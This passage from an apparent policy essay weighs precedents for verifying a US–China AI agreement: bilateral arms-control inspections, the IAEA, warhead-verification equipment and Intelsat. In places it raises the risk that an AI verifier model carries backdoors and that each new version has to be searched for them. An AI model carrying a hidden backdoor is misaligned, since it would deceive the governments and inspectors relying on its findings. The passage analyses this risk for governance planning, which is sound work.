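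An agreement between the United States and China would fall into the first group, where rivals have nearly always inspected each other. This favours separate verifiers over a single shared one. That could change if other countries joined. Two states need two inspection arrangements, one in each direction, but a hundred states that all inspected one another would need 9,900. A common inspectorate, perhaps with a common verifier, would then save much work. Chennery and colleagues therefore recommend that governments begin with bilateral oversight of AI laboratories and meanwhile prepare an international inspectorate.

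Outside and treaty bodies also ran 9 of the 13 mechanisms for challenges, in which inspectors follow up a suspicion, perhaps because an accused state finds it harder to dismiss a neutral body's finding as politically motivated. But states have tended not to formally challenge a suspect backed by a great power. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore propose that unusual patterns of computing trigger an inspection without a government first making an accusation. This may be the most useful idea in the Uppsala work for the United States and China, since both are great powers.

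These figures are weak evidence, though. Thirty-one agreements is a small sample, and the 99 mechanisms add little to it because those in the same treaty came out of the same negotiation. Many of the two-state agreements were between Washington and Moscow, so the 95 per cent may partly reflect the habits of one pair of governments. The number of agreements is also uncertain, since Andersson Sundén and colleagues give 33 for the same 99 mechanisms. The sample leaves out failed talks, including any that failed because the two sides could not agree on who should inspect.

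The comparison also covers who carried out the inspections, not who made the equipment, so it can't show whether two states that insist on inspecting each other would be willing to use an instrument they had built together.

### An inspectorate instead of a laboratory

Some people who want strict limits on AI think a CERN for AI is a distraction. They argue that the version governments might pay for is another laboratory, which would trail the leading companies and do little for safety, while more helpful versions, such as merging all the leading developers during a pause, are politically unrealistic. They think the world lacks rules and enforcement more than research, so governments should first agree on red lines and then create a body like the IAEA to police them.

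This is a fair objection to a joint laboratory, but an AI verifier is a tool that such an inspectorate could use. History also only partly supports putting the rules first. The IAEA was founded in 1957, eleven years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature. That treaty obliges most of the world to accept IAEA inspections.

The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. It compares what governments report with its inspectors' measurements and with other sources, such as trade data and scientific papers, so a false report may conflict with other evidence. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 of the agency's tools to see which would work for AI. Many depend on measuring nuclear material, but several do not. Independent researchers could start a database of public information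 about AI projects without permission. An inventory of every chip in a data centre would be more informative, but collecting one would require a central body with the power to demand it, and no such body exists.

The International Atomic Energy Agency has a mixed record. For decades it concentrated on the sites that governments declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections. Governments then gave the inspectors wider powers, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds no known major failure of the strengthened system.

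Baker also notes that all of the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. Washington and Moscow accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for the long-range missiles that mattered more. Baker argues that, with enough preparation, checking large training runs through their chips would be no harder than what nuclear inspectors have already done. That preparation includes finding secure ways to check the chips themselves, so Cankaya's doubts about whether rivals could ever trust the same complex chip are a serious problem for the argument.

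*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. It lists the common objections to the comparison: AI has uses throughout the economy, it is hard to detect, private companies develop it, and it changes fast and unpredictably.

Perhaps the most important difference is that AI has no equivalent of plutonium, which is rare, gives off radiation and is the hardest part of a bomb to get. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a weapon, and new ideas do not reduce that amount. Chips are the nearest substitute, but better algorithms need fewer of them, so a limit that was strict at signing will soon be loose. The same chips can also train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so an inspector can count them correctly and still not know whether their use is dangerous.

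Recruiting staff would also be difficult. International inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An AI verifier could reduce the number of inspectors needed, but somebody would still have to search each version of it for backdoors, and AI companies pay the most to the people best able to do that.

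Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where it breaks down, because it helps to know that a policy that worked for nuclear weapons would fail for AI. Failed policies can be instructive too. After the Second World War, the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear work under an international body. According to one study in the review, the Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as a way to cement American dominance. Beijing might see a verifier that began as an American model in much the same way.

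Only states without nuclear weapons must accept the IAEA's full inspections. The United States, Russia and China each offer a list of facilities that the agency may inspect, and the rest are off limits. The agency's methods may well transfer to AI, but it has never had authority over the governments that matter most to a US–China agreement.

### The satellite company owned by governments

In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar suggest Intelsat as a model for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match the best people at essentially all economically important mental work. Intelsat was the international organisation that built and owned the first global network of communications satellites. MacAskill returns to the idea in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look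 like* (2026). Neither work is about verification, but Intelsat did manage a technology with obvious strategic value.

The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed Intelsat's founding agreement in 1964. Votes depended on expected use, which gave the United States 60.1 per cent. Fourteen kinds of decision required the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent, so Washington needed some European support. For a few of these, including budgets and launches, the extra share fell to 8.5 per cent if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5 per cent, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them indefinitely. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously.

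The network's first satellite went up in 1965, and its coverage became global in 1969, in time for the moon landing. The founders had saved time by signing temporary rules and promising to renegotiate them. The permanent agreement, in force from 1973, capped the American vote at 40 per cent.

Intelsat also coped with rapid change, going through four generations of satellites between 1965 and 1971. But members did not have to search each new satellite for sabotage, because anyone could tell whether a telephone call had got through. Intelsat, like ITER, could also exclude the most sensitive work, because the armed forces had separate systems for their secret messages.

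Intelsat was created without the Soviet Union, the main rival of the United States. The United States kept the first negotiations away from the United Nations partly for fear that the Soviets would stall them, and in 1971 the Soviets set up a competing network, Intersputnik. Forethought concedes that AGI would have far more important military uses than satellites, and considers an Intelsat for AGI feasible if membership stays limited, perhaps to the United States and its closest intelligence partners. It also notes that including China could reduce the danger of a race or a war. A verifier would serve no purpose without China, so the limited membership that makes Intelsat a feasible model for building AI makes it unsuitable as a model for checking rivals.

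Its voting rules would also need changing. Votes in proportion to use would give the most say to whichever state had the most data centres to inspect. The parties could instead give the United States and China 40 per cent each and other members the remaining 20, and require a simple majority for any finding. Neither power could pass a finding against the other or block one on its own, but a few smaller countries would decide every serious dispute. Temporary rules with a fixed date for renegotiation would be easier to borrow, and would suit a technology that nobody can predict ten years ahead.

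### What the four precedents leave out

| Precedent | Secrecy | Distrust of components | Speed of change | Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jointly developed warhead equipment | Very close to the verifier's problem | Very close, but never fully solved | Almost none | Moderate, since states chose what to submit |
| Votkinsk and CargoScan | Limited to a few measurements | Avoided, because the inspecting side built the scanner | Slow | High |
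| IAEA | Mostly civilian facilities | Present, but the agency can usually use its own instruments | Slow | High, but the great powers choose which sites to open |
| Intelsat | Military traffic kept separate | Little | Fast | High, but shared mainly among allies |

The arms-control projects offer precedents that the physics projects lack. The information barrier is a way to ask a narrow question about something secret, and Votkinsk showed that rivals will accept each other's instruments at important sites. The IAEA has methods for comparing different kinds of evidence and has learned to look beyond declared sites. Intelsat is the only one of the four that replaced its main equipment every couple of years, but its members also had the least reason to fear sabotage.

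None of the four precedents required anyone to trust a component that learns. Engineers can compare the plutonium box with its design, and if they build it around an old enough processor, they can check the chip under a microscope. Once both sides have accepted the box, they can seal it and guard it for decades. The Chinese neural network for checking warheads is the closest to a verifier that learns, but the physics it learned will never change. An AI verifier for AI agreements would learn its behaviour from examples that rivals had supplied, and both governments would have to accept a new version, perhaps every year, for as long as the agreement lasted.
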